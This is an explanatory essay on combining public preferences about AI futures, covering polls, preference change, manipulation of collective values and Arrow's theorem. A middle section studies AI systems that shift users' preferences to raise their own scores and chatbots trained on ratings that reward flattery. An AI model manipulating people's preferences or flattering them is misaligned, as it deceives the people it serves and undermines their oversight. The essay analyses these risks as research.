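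Whether most Americans say they oppose superintelligence also depends on what they are asked. Anthis and colleagues found that 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. Blue Rose found that 45% wanted no superintelligent agents at all. A person can consistently oppose companies building such systems and still accept them from a public laboratory, or later, or in small numbers.

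Questions about extinction vary even more. In September 2026, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were somewhat or very concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Yet *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and just 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. These answers are compatible, since a person can worry about something she thinks unlikely. But they show that a percentage conveys little about how much an issue matters to people compared with everything else.

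Results also depend on how respondents are found. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random and left out panels that anyone can join. As his reason, he cites a poll of the second kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%. Blue Rose used web panels for its March slides. If its November respondents came from panels open to anyone, the results could be off by more than the margin of error. Such an error could plausibly erase the majority for the stop button, but it is much less likely to turn the 65% against a world without work into a minority.

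Roser's comparison is good evidence that Americans are wary of AI. But the surveys ask mainly about AI in general, and a person who is more concerned than excited could want either Halt or Tools with strict rules.

### Choosing among twelve futures

In 2017, the Future of Life Institute ran a survey that was closer to a vote on whole futures. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 respondents. The survey accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The book describes 12 scenarios for the coming millennia, some with superintelligence and some without, and the survey asked people which they preferred. It also asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and what a future civilisation should strive for.

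The respondents chose to take part, and many presumably found the survey through the book or the institute. They had probably thought about superintelligence more than most people, and may have been keener on it. A large number of answers makes the estimate of these people's views more precise, but doesn't make them more representative. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what Americans, let alone humanity, wanted in 2017, or to work out whether opinion has changed since.

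Even a perfect sample would have left most of each person's ranking unknown, because naming one favourite among twelve scenarios shows their preference in only 11 of the 66 possible pairs. Tegmark's names for the scenarios, such as "egalitarian utopia" and "enslaved god", would also have influenced the answers.

Open questions avoid that problem, but people tend to answer them with options for what to do. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 voters wrote what people should do to earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many gave advice for a changing job market, recommending skilled trades or work that relies on care and human connection. Only some questioned the place of earned income in society, which is closer to a view about the future as a whole.

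The US polls support at most a partial ranking. Most Americans rank something like Handover low, at least as they imagine it. The polls don't show whether more people would prefer Halt or Tools, because almost no pollster asks people to compare the two. A shared wish to avoid Handover could still guide policy.

### From principles to particular uses

Americans agree most when the question is general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such principles might seem to be the core of a collective goal.

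People who agree on general principles may disagree about how to apply them. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg questioned about 240 registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. More than nine in ten agreed with each general principle, such as majority rule and the freedom of minorities to criticise majority decisions. Agreement fell below 90% on all ten statements that applied these principles to particular cases. Fewer than half would have let a Communist give a speech in favour of communism, and about half thought that only people who were well informed about the issue should vote in a city referendum.

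The voters weren't necessarily being hypocritical. A particular case involves things the general statement left out, such as security or competent government, and people weigh these differently.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, but that people still prefer humans to make consequential decisions. People who share this preference for human control may still disagree about which decisions are consequential. In a YouGov survey, *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, people judged what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do.

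| Use | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on investments and finance | 40% | 35% |
| Personalised legal advice | 27% | 49% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
| Definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 62% |
| Recommending how people should vote | 11% | 73% |

Nearly everyone in this survey could have endorsed human control, but respondents split almost evenly over financial advice. Around a fifth didn't know what to say about several of the uses, though these are far more familiar than Handover.

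People also disagree about what they want from chatbots. In 2026, researchers analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, a dataset covering people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. But people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the AI to give unpopular views. A chatbot that always reported the expert consensus would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

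These figures probably understate agreement, because a person who doesn't mention truthfulness may still want it. If the researchers had asked about it directly, far more than 49% would surely have said yes. But a direct question would have hidden the differences in what people meant, which came out only because they answered in their own words. The answers also conflicted. Some people wanted AI to behave like a human and others objected, and people were also divided over guardrails, the limits on what an AI will do. Many distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a simple question about whether AI should do something would miss.

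### Outside the United States

Only about 4% of the world's people live in the US, and their views may be unusual. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study which found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". If that pattern holds, a collective goal based on American polls would give too much weight to worry. People in poorer countries might also be more willing to accept a very different future because they have less to lose, though Gallup's finding is only consistent with that guess and doesn't establish it.

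British adults share some of the American unease. Hale (2026) reports in *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers* that nearly half would get rid of generative AI entirely, and that younger people were the most opposed. Getting rid of it goes further than the Blue Rose button, which would stop AI from advancing but leave today's tools in place. For *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) surveyed 2,911 UK adults and held five focus groups, partly out of frustration with polls that sort people into excited or afraid.

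Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, describe the widest comparison of policy options, a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, with support ranging from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK.

The survey also described different effects of workplace AI on jobs. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI was described as destroying jobs without making firms more profitable, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the effect on jobs mattered more than ideology and shifted opinion across the political spectrum. People were therefore judging the rules largely by their expected consequences. To act on these answers, a government would first have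 to predict how AI will affect jobs, which the survey does not show.

The majorities for an independent authority are the closest thing in these polls to international agreement, but supporters may disagree about whether it should enforce Halt, license the systems in Tools or supervise the move to Handover.

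## Whose preferences, and when: change, influence and people not yet born

A poll records what people say on one day, but an AI might act on the results for decades. In that time, people would change their minds, possibly because of the AI's influence, and children who never answered the poll would grow up. Someone has to decide whether to count each person's earlier or later preferences, and whether to count people who don't exist yet.

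### How often people change their answers

The best evidence on changes of mind covers days rather than decades, and a much narrower choice than one between futures. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including number of dependent children, years of life a transplant would add, and drinking habits before diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in up to five sessions within two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients and features each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

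The results cover 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the two had equal numbers of advantages. Another 823 people passed the checks but dropped out before finishing a third session, so those who stayed may be more consistent than most.

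People also changed their answers more often when they weighed many features, or when their other answers implied that they favoured the two patients almost equally. Small random variations in someone's judgement would produce much the same pattern, because they would flip close calls far more often than easy ones. Keswani and colleagues therefore seem too quick to take the pattern as a sign that the changes are more than random noise.

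A person can change her answers without changing how she decides. If two patients seem almost equal to her, she may pick different ones on different days while still caring about the same things. To look for changes in how people decide, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session to estimate how much each feature mattered to that person. They then used the models from different sessions to predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs, and measured how much the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

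The researchers split people at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| | Way of deciding more stable | Way of deciding less stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers more stable** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Answers less stable** | 55 people | 153 people |

A split at the median labels about half of the people "less stable" however steady they all are. The two measures also overlap, because 60 erratic answers will produce a different model each session even if the person's priorities never change. The clearest evidence of real change therefore comes from the 49 people whose answers held steady while their models changed. They relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.

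In principle, the two kinds of instability make a trained AI model less accurate in different ways. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong 20% of the time, and that rate won't change. If her priorities shift, a model trained on her old answers will get steadily worse. The researchers found signs of both. When they trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for people who were more stable on both. People less stable on only one measure fell in between, and which measure it was made no clear difference. For the least stable group, errors also grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests.

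Most people gave the same answer most of the time, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to record preferences. But Tools and Handover differ in many more ways than two kidney patients do, and people's answers have more time to change over twenty years than over two weeks.

### Four reasons that preferences change

Some changes are *noise*, which comes from tiredness, distraction or a near tie, and repeated questions can average it out.

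Other changes come from *learning*. A person discovers a fact, or works out what matters to her by facing a series of hard choices or discussing them with others. A collective goal should follow her later view, since she would say it is better informed. But learning and noise can look the same from outside. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have settled on what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the ones to use, or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't separate these explanations using records of choices, and need to ask people for their reasons.

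A third kind of change is *adaptation* to circumstances. In the fable, a fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe people who stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing why they stopped. Amartya Sen saw the same process among people in lasting poverty. He often cited a survey of widowed people near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the men said they were ill or in indifferent health and hardly any of the women did, though the women were unlikely to have been healthier. If a collective goal were built from such answers, the people who had lowered their expectations most would get the least from it.

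Elster suggested that an adapted preference, unlike one learned from experience, should reverse when the lost option comes back. Suppose the nurse stops missing her profession after twenty years of Handover. By Elster's test, she has merely adapted if she wants it back as soon as hospitals start hiring people again. But in Handover, hospitals might never hire people again, and then nobody could run the test.

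The philosopher Martha Nussbaum responded to this problem with a list of things that every person should be able to do, such as living a life of normal length and having some control over her surroundings. Lacking one of these counts as a loss even if the person says she doesn't mind. This protects people from their own low expectations, but it also overrules them. The approach needs care because much adaptation is healthy. Someone who goes blind and builds a life she loves has adapted, and it would be insulting to treat her satisfaction as a mistake.

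The last kind is *deliberate influence*, where somebody sets out to change what others want. Advertisers and propagandists do this, but so do teachers and therapists. Most people would discard preferences produced by deceit and keep those produced by a good education, though they would disagree about what counts as a good education.

A sensible rule for handling changes in preferences would average out random fluctuations, accept changes that come from learning, discount adaptation to deprivation and exclude the effects of deceit. Applying it takes moral judgement at nearly every step. When a young woman leaves a strict religious community, she may say that she has learned something, while her parents say that outsiders have corrupted her. They could agree on everything that led her to leave and still disagree about whether she changed for the better. Kanwal and Tran (2026) reach the same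 conclusion about AI in *Constructive Alignment*. Once designers admit that preferences change, they can't say what a system should aim at without deciding which changes are improvements.

### Choosing for a self with other values

Even when a change in someone's values is clearly genuine, it isn't obvious how much the later values should count today. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used this question to attack the view that rationality means serving one's own interests over a whole life. On that view, a person should give far more weight to benefits in her own life than to benefits in other people's, but the timing of a benefit within her life doesn't matter. Parfit thought it was unstable to combine partiality between people with impartiality between times. If a person may ignore other people's aims because they aren't hers, she could also ignore her own future aims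 because she doesn't have them yet. And it is hard to see why she must be impartial between times but not between people.

Past values are just as hard to handle. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band, lost all interest, and now wants to study physics. She receives offers to do each on the same day. Parfit held that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, so on his view she should choose physics. Luper doubts Parfit's argument for this view in *Past Desires and the Dead*.

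Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive, deciding for them all. The present self uses her own current beliefs about what will happen, since these already take account of the evidence. To value each outcome, she takes a weighted average of the scores her different selves would give it.

Suppose the nurse now gives Tools 70 points and Handover 20. Her values would stay the same in Tools, but after some years in Handover she would give it 90. If her present and later selves count equally, the scores are:

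Tools = (0.5 × 70) + (0.5 × 70) = 70

Handover = (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 90) = 55

She should therefore choose Tools. But if her later self has 80% of the weight, Handover scores 4 + 72 = 76 and wins. The answer switches when the later self's weight passes about 71%. The calculation also assumes that both selves use the same scale, so 90 points from one mean as much as 90 from the other. Pettigrew spends a chapter defending such comparisons.

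Pettigrew sets the weights by building on Parfit's idea that what matters between selves is how closely they are connected. A later self counts for more if it will share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values, and a past self counts for more if it made sacrifices that benefit the present one. Under this approach the nurse would probably favour Tools, because her later self in Handover would have lost a value central to her now.

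In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the theory gives little practical guidance, because rationality puts almost no limits on the weights. Her example is Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that, once retired, he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Connectedness favours his present self, so he should commit the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self, because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula can accommodate that weighting but doesn't supply the moral judgement behind it.

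The objection is more serious for a collective goal than for a pension, because Fernanda can at least choose her own weights. An AI combining billions of people's preferences would need weights for each person's selves at different times, as well as for the people themselves. Whoever set those weights could decide between Tools and Handover without changing anyone's answers.

### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

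An AI with enough influence over the nurse's life could also determine what her later self is like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is probably the first general formal treatment of this problem. In the standard model of an AI agent, a Markov decision process, the agent chooses a series of actions and one fixed reward function scores each step. The paper's version adds the person's state of mind, which determines how she scores a step and which the AI's actions can change. She can then give the same step different scores in different states of mind, so an instruction to maximise her score is ambiguous.

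In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first and scores the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. Suppose leaving him alone always scores 0 and the AI acts three times.

| Whose scores count | Show every time | Leave him alone | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
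| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show |

Existing systems resemble all three rows. A recommender system that learns from clicks is close to the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers is closer to the last, and can reward flattery.

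Relying on Bob's original preferences looks safest only because he began as a sceptic. If he had begun as a believer, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever stopped believing. Serving someone's original preferences can also change what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was miserable and no longer wanted to be a poet.

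The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each one either encourages influence that people could reasonably object to or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective allows a course of action only if every version of the person that could arise finds it at least as good as having the AI do nothing. In Bob's case, the only course of action that meets this condition is for the AI to do nothing.

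The scores alone aren't enough to decide which Bob to trust. They could be identical if the example involved a reluctant child and piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and many parents would then side with the later self.

A collective goal that an AI can influence is circular in the same way. Suppose people instruct an AI to bring about whatever future the public prefers, and it steers towards Handover. Years later, polls show that most people like Handover. Their approval is sincere, but the policy produced the approval that now justifies it. A different policy might have produced equally sincere approval of Tools.

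Long-term goals make this worse. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the second set is easier to satisfy in the long run, an AI that scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment will do best by changing them, provided it plans far enough ahead. Bob's conversion gains nothing overall over two steps, but it gains 9,800 points over a hundred. Shortening the planning horizon isn't a reliable solution, because it can favour clickbait, which gets attention today but reduces trust later.

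Kanwal and Tran continue Carroll and colleagues' work on this problem. They assume that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, and cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing users' feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The shift was tiny, and a mood is not a preference about the future, but the shift happened without anyone trying to persuade the users of anything.

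They propose limiting how a system may change people, and letting it pursue people's wellbeing only within those limits. One limit caps the total difference between a person's likely preferences after using the system and those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. It also caps the change at any one step. Other limits require that the system doesn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and that people approve of how things went when they look back.

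Bob's case shows why the limits have to be combined. As a believer, he would look back and approve, so the test of approval in hindsight would allow the AI's influence on him. The limit on false beliefs would rule it out, assuming the conspiracy theories are false. But someone can come to prefer Handover without believing anything false, and then the cap on total change is needed to rule out the influence.

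That cap depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention fails where people's present preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because it would preserve that harm. After a handover, once AI has run the economy for a generation, nobody can say what people would have wanted without it. The proposal is also still a mathematical sketch and has not been tested on real people.

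### People who do not exist yet

Unborn people can't answer a poll, and the future we choose helps determine which people are born. Pettigrew gives a small-scale example. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different, healthy child. Yet if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and wouldn't swap that child for any other.

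Parfit called the underlying puzzle the non-identity problem. The child with the illness can't easily complain about Deborah's choice, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Large policies also change who is born, across whole populations. Handover would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so almost nobody alive under it would have been born under Tools.

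Asking what future people would want therefore can't settle the choice. Suppose people born into Tools would mostly value skilled work and people born into Handover would mostly value leisure. Each population would rank its own future first, so a planner who promised to respect future people's wishes could justify either choice.

Pettigrew calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning deeply mistaken because it relies on a single future self to judge both outcomes. He would instead compare how each outcome looks to the self who would live in it. For populations, this means comparing how well life in Tools suits the people of Tools with how well life in Handover suits the people of Handover. This comparison is better, but it favours whichever future contains the people who are easiest to please. An AI that helped to shape the next generation could produce such people, just as it could convert Bob.

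Counting only people alive now would avoid these difficulties, but it is hard to defend when the decision binds people for centuries. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes two principles that political philosophers use to decide who gets a say. One includes everyone subject to a decision, and the other includes everyone it affects. Taken at face value, both principles include people not yet born.

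However, if people not yet born counted equally, their preferences would outweigh those of everyone alive. At about 130 million births a year, more people will be born in the next 65 years than are alive today. Nobody can ask them what they want, so the collective goal would rest mostly on guesses about their preferences.

Some guesses about what unborn people will want are much safer than others. They will almost certainly want clean air, enough food and some say over their own lives. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when a system is unsure what a person wants, it should protect her ability to shape her own future. They are writing about living users, but the idea suits unborn people even better. It counts against any future that later generations couldn't change, including a Handover without a working off switch.

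### Three routes to manipulating a collective value

If an AI acts on society's combined values, anyone who can alter the combination can steer the AI. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, defines manipulation broadly as any action that changes the result in the manipulator's favour. On this definition, some manipulation is good. Campaigners for women's suffrage changed whose values counted, and teachers of ethics change what their students value.

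The first route is to change who is counted. Designers can count only people who are likely to agree with them, and outsiders can change who is counted after the rules are fixed. In one of Baum's examples, a country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country kills the first country's population. The AI then follows the rival's values. The counting rule has been applied as written, and it has no provision against the killing. Past violence has a similar effect. Baum argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples left fewer people alive today who place great value on nature and future generations. If AI systems ever gain a vote, someone could win by making many copies of a system that shares their preferences.

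The second route is to change what people value, by methods ranging from honest argument through propaganda to forced assimilation. An easier version is to ask loaded questions, which distort the record of people's values without changing the values themselves. Voters can also distort the record by misreporting their preferences to get a better result.

The third route is to change how the values are combined. Suppose five of nine voters prefer Halt and four prefer Tools, so Halt wins a direct vote. Now suppose the voters are split into three districts. The first has three Halt supporters, and each of the others has one Halt supporter and two Tools supporters. Tools wins two of the three districts, although nobody has changed their mind and every vote has counted once.

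Some designs are plainly unfair, but Baum points out that many others are defensible. Designers could count everyone equally or give more weight to strongly held values, and they could use people's present values or those they would hold after reflection. A designer could work out which of these options leads to the outcome she wants, and then defend it on principle. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, because her stated reasons could be good ones.

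A standard for telling good manipulation from bad can't come from society's combined values, since those depend on which manipulations have already happened. Baum suggests that designers could combine two standards, for example by having an AI mainly promote wellbeing and follow society's values wherever doing so would reduce wellbeing only slightly. Killing the people who disagree would then count as a serious harm, regardless of how it changed society's combined values. But the designers would have to choose the main standard themselves, and people who disagreed with it couldn't remove it by voting.

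## Combining rankings: majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Even if everyone has a complete ranking of Halt, Tools and Handover that never changes, and pollsters record every ranking perfectly, majority voting can fail to produce a collective ranking. For example, suppose people are divided into three groups of equal size.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Halt | Tools | Handover |
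| Builders | Tools | Handover | Halt |
| Distrustful | Handover | Halt | Tools |

The Cautious want as little AI as possible. The Builders want strong AI, preferably under human direction. The Distrustful fear that Tools would concentrate power in whoever directs the AI. Their first choice is AI that no person directs, and their second is no stronger AI at all.

Each ranking is sensible, but together they produce a *majority cycle*. Two-thirds of people prefer Halt to Tools (the Cautious and the Distrustful), two-thirds prefer Tools to Handover (the Cautious and the Builders), and two-thirds prefer Handover to Halt (the Builders and the Distrustful). Whichever future the group adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer one specific alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

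### Whoever orders the votes picks the winner

Suppose a chair puts two futures to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining one.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Halt beats Tools | Handover beats Halt | Handover |
| Tools beats Handover | Halt beats Tools | Halt |
| Handover beats Halt | Tools beats Handover | Tools |

The future that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the outcome by choosing the order.

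Voters could try to stop this by thinking ahead. If the first vote is between Halt and Tools, the Cautious can see that a win for Halt will lead to Handover, which they like least. If they vote for Tools instead, Tools wins both votes. But if everyone thinks ahead, the three orders still produce three different winners, so the chair can still decide the result by picking a different order.

The same thing can happen without a chair if the timing of inventions determines the order of the votes. A society that voted between Halt and Tools would choose Halt, the moratorium. If Handover later looked feasible, the society would vote to replace Halt with Handover.

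### Arrow's five conditions

Condorcet and his successors studied voting rules one at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow started instead from conditions that a good rule should meet, and asked which rules meet them. In the modern version there are five:

1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must work whatever rankings people have, including the three in the example.
2. *Social ordering.* The result must be a ranking of Halt, Tools and Handover. Ties are fine, but cycles aren't.
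3. *The Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers Tools to Handover, the collective ranking must put Tools above Handover.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of Halt and Tools must depend only on how each person ranks those two. If people change their minds about Handover alone, Halt and Tools must keep their order.
5. *Non-dictatorship.* There must be no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

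Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives. Majority voting fails the second condition because it can produce cycles. Copying one person's ranking fails the fifth, which rules out a dictator. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking, such as the Borda count, fail the fourth because the collective order of two alternatives can depend on how people rank a third.

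### Why only a dictator is left

A standard proof assumes that a rule meets the first four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator. A group is *decisive* if the collective ranking puts one future above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, down to a single person, who is the dictator.

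The proof first shows that a group that can decide the collective ranking of one pair of futures can decide it for every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts Halt above Tools whenever everyone in a certain group wants this and everyone else wants the opposite. Now suppose the group's members all rank Halt first, Tools second and Handover third, while everyone else ranks Tools first and the other two in either order.

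- Halt must be above Tools, because the group gets its way on that pair.
- Tools must be above Handover, because everyone agrees on it.
- Halt must therefore be above Handover, because the result has to be a consistent ranking.

Independence means that opinions about Tools can't affect the collective order of Halt and Handover. The outsiders could have had any opinion about Halt and Handover, so the collective ranking puts Halt above Handover whenever everyone in the group does. Similar arguments cover the other pairs, so the group is decisive.

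Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Give one part the ranking of the Cautious, the other part that of the Builders, and everyone outside the group that of the Distrustful. Both parts prefer Tools to Handover, so the collective ranking must too. There are then two possibilities for how it ranks Halt and Handover.

- If the collective ranking puts Halt above Handover, the Cautious part has got its way against everyone else, so it is decisive.
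- If it doesn't, Handover is level with Halt or above it. Tools is above Handover, so Tools must be above Halt. Only the Builders part wants that, so the Builders part is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive, so the same argument applies to that group. If each split is as even as possible, it takes at most 33 splits to get from eight billion people to one. That person is a dictator, which breaks the fifth condition.

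The proof relies on the same three rankings that produced the majority cycle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a formal generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. It credits D'Antoni with proving this for rankings without ties, and Livson and Prokopenko with extending the proof to all rankings.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone and must handle every possible pattern of them. Arrow required rules to handle every pattern because he thought of people choosing a rule before they knew anyone's preferences. He accepted that this requirement is too strong when some patterns can't occur. For example, a rule for dividing a pie among selfish people needn't handle someone who wants a smaller slice.

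Someone who already had everyone's rankings could check whether majority voting produces a cycle. If it doesn't, Arrow's theorem is no objection to using the result. But choosing a rule after seeing the rankings would make it easier for a designer to rig the result in the way Baum describes.

Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking helps only to a limited extent. Suppose the rule must be consistent about which futures are strictly better but can be inconsistent about ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, an oligarchy then holds power. The collective ranking puts one future above another if every oligarch prefers it, and never does so if any oligarch prefers the other. If everyone is an oligarch, everyone has a veto, and Halt, Tools and Handover all tie because people disagree about every pair. If only a few people are oligarchs, they can overrule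 everyone else whenever they agree.

### Futures that differ in many ways

The Distrustful judge the three futures by the concentration of power rather than the amount of AI. Tools is in the middle on the amount of AI, but they place it at the far end on the concentration of power. Real futures differ in many more respects, including income, privacy and the chance of reversing course, which makes majority voting far less stable.

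Suppose the same three groups vote on how to share the income from AI, and each cares only about its own share. Proposal A is in force at the start.

| Proposal | Cautious | Builders | Distrustful | Groups that prefer it to the previous proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| B | 35 | 35 | 0 | Cautious and Builders |
| C | 40 | 0 | 5 | Cautious and Distrustful |
| D | 0 | 5 | 10 | Builders and Distrustful |

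After three majority votes, every group is worse off than at the start, and total income has fallen from 90 to 15. All three groups would now vote to return to A, completing a cycle.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that examples like this are normal when options vary along several dimensions. Given almost any two options, a series of majority votes can lead from one to the other, even if everyone prefers the starting point. He made only weak assumptions about voters: small changes in an option don't cause sudden jumps in how much a person likes it, and no two people have identical preferences over any region of options.

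The main exception is a set of options that includes one no other option can beat. Each voter's favourite can be drawn as a dot on a map with one feature of the future on each axis. A median line is any line with no more than half the dots on either side. If voters always prefer the option closer to their favourite, an option is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it. The favourites of a large group are almost never arranged symmetrically enough for this to happen.

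McKelvey's theorem shows that these paths exist, but following one may be impractical. According to Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, the chair must know everyone's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals. Voters must support whichever option they prefer in each vote, however small the difference, without thinking ahead. Even then, moving far from the centre of opinion usually takes a very long series of votes or proposals that swing wildly back and forth. The chair is limited further if the existing arrangement must always enter the final vote, because proposal D would then lose to A.

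These limits are reassuring for parliaments, but less so if an AI sets the agenda. Russell proposes a system with a detailed model of every person's preferences. Such a system would know far more about voters than any human chair, and could draft as many proposals as it needed.

Cycles can occur even when people want the same things. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) consider people who differ only in how patient they are. For example, three such voters might choose between plans that would each pay everyone the same income from AI over three decades. Jackson and Yariv prove that any voting rule will cycle for some mixtures of patience, unless it sometimes sides with one person against everyone else.

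| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Y | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| Z | 9 | 12 | 10 |

The first voter counts only the first decade and ranks the plans X, Y, Z. The second gives each decade half the weight of the one before, which makes X worth 16.5, Y 18.5 and Z 17.5, so she ranks them Y, Z, X. The third adds up all three decades and ranks them Z, X, Y. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, although all three voters simply want more income.

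### How often cycles occur

Cycles are rarer in real elections than these results might suggest. For comparison, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance of a cycle at one in 16 if every way of dividing a very large electorate among the six possible rankings of three options is equally likely.

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) examines surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries for cycles. Voters had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings. In all 212 parliamentary elections, one party would have beaten every other in a one-to-one vote. Among the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle that left no such winner, and that cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.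 They also checked every set of three parties or candidates and found cycles in only 5 of 8,099.

*Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) draws on a database of 1,079 ranked-ballot elections. In all but 18, there was a set of candidates, one for each seat, who would each have beaten every candidate outside the set head-to-head.

Researchers have found a few possible exceptions. *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler, 2009) identifies a cycle in a 2004 referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern. *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) reports signs of another in 2015 polls of US Republican voters, whose collective preferences may have cycled between Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker.

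Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. People tend to rate a party lower the further it is from them on the left-right scale, so few voters rank a centrist party last. Yet in most of the elections, the researchers needed two or three dimensions to describe the ratings adequately. So having several dimensions doesn't make cycles common, at least when voters choose among a handful of parties.

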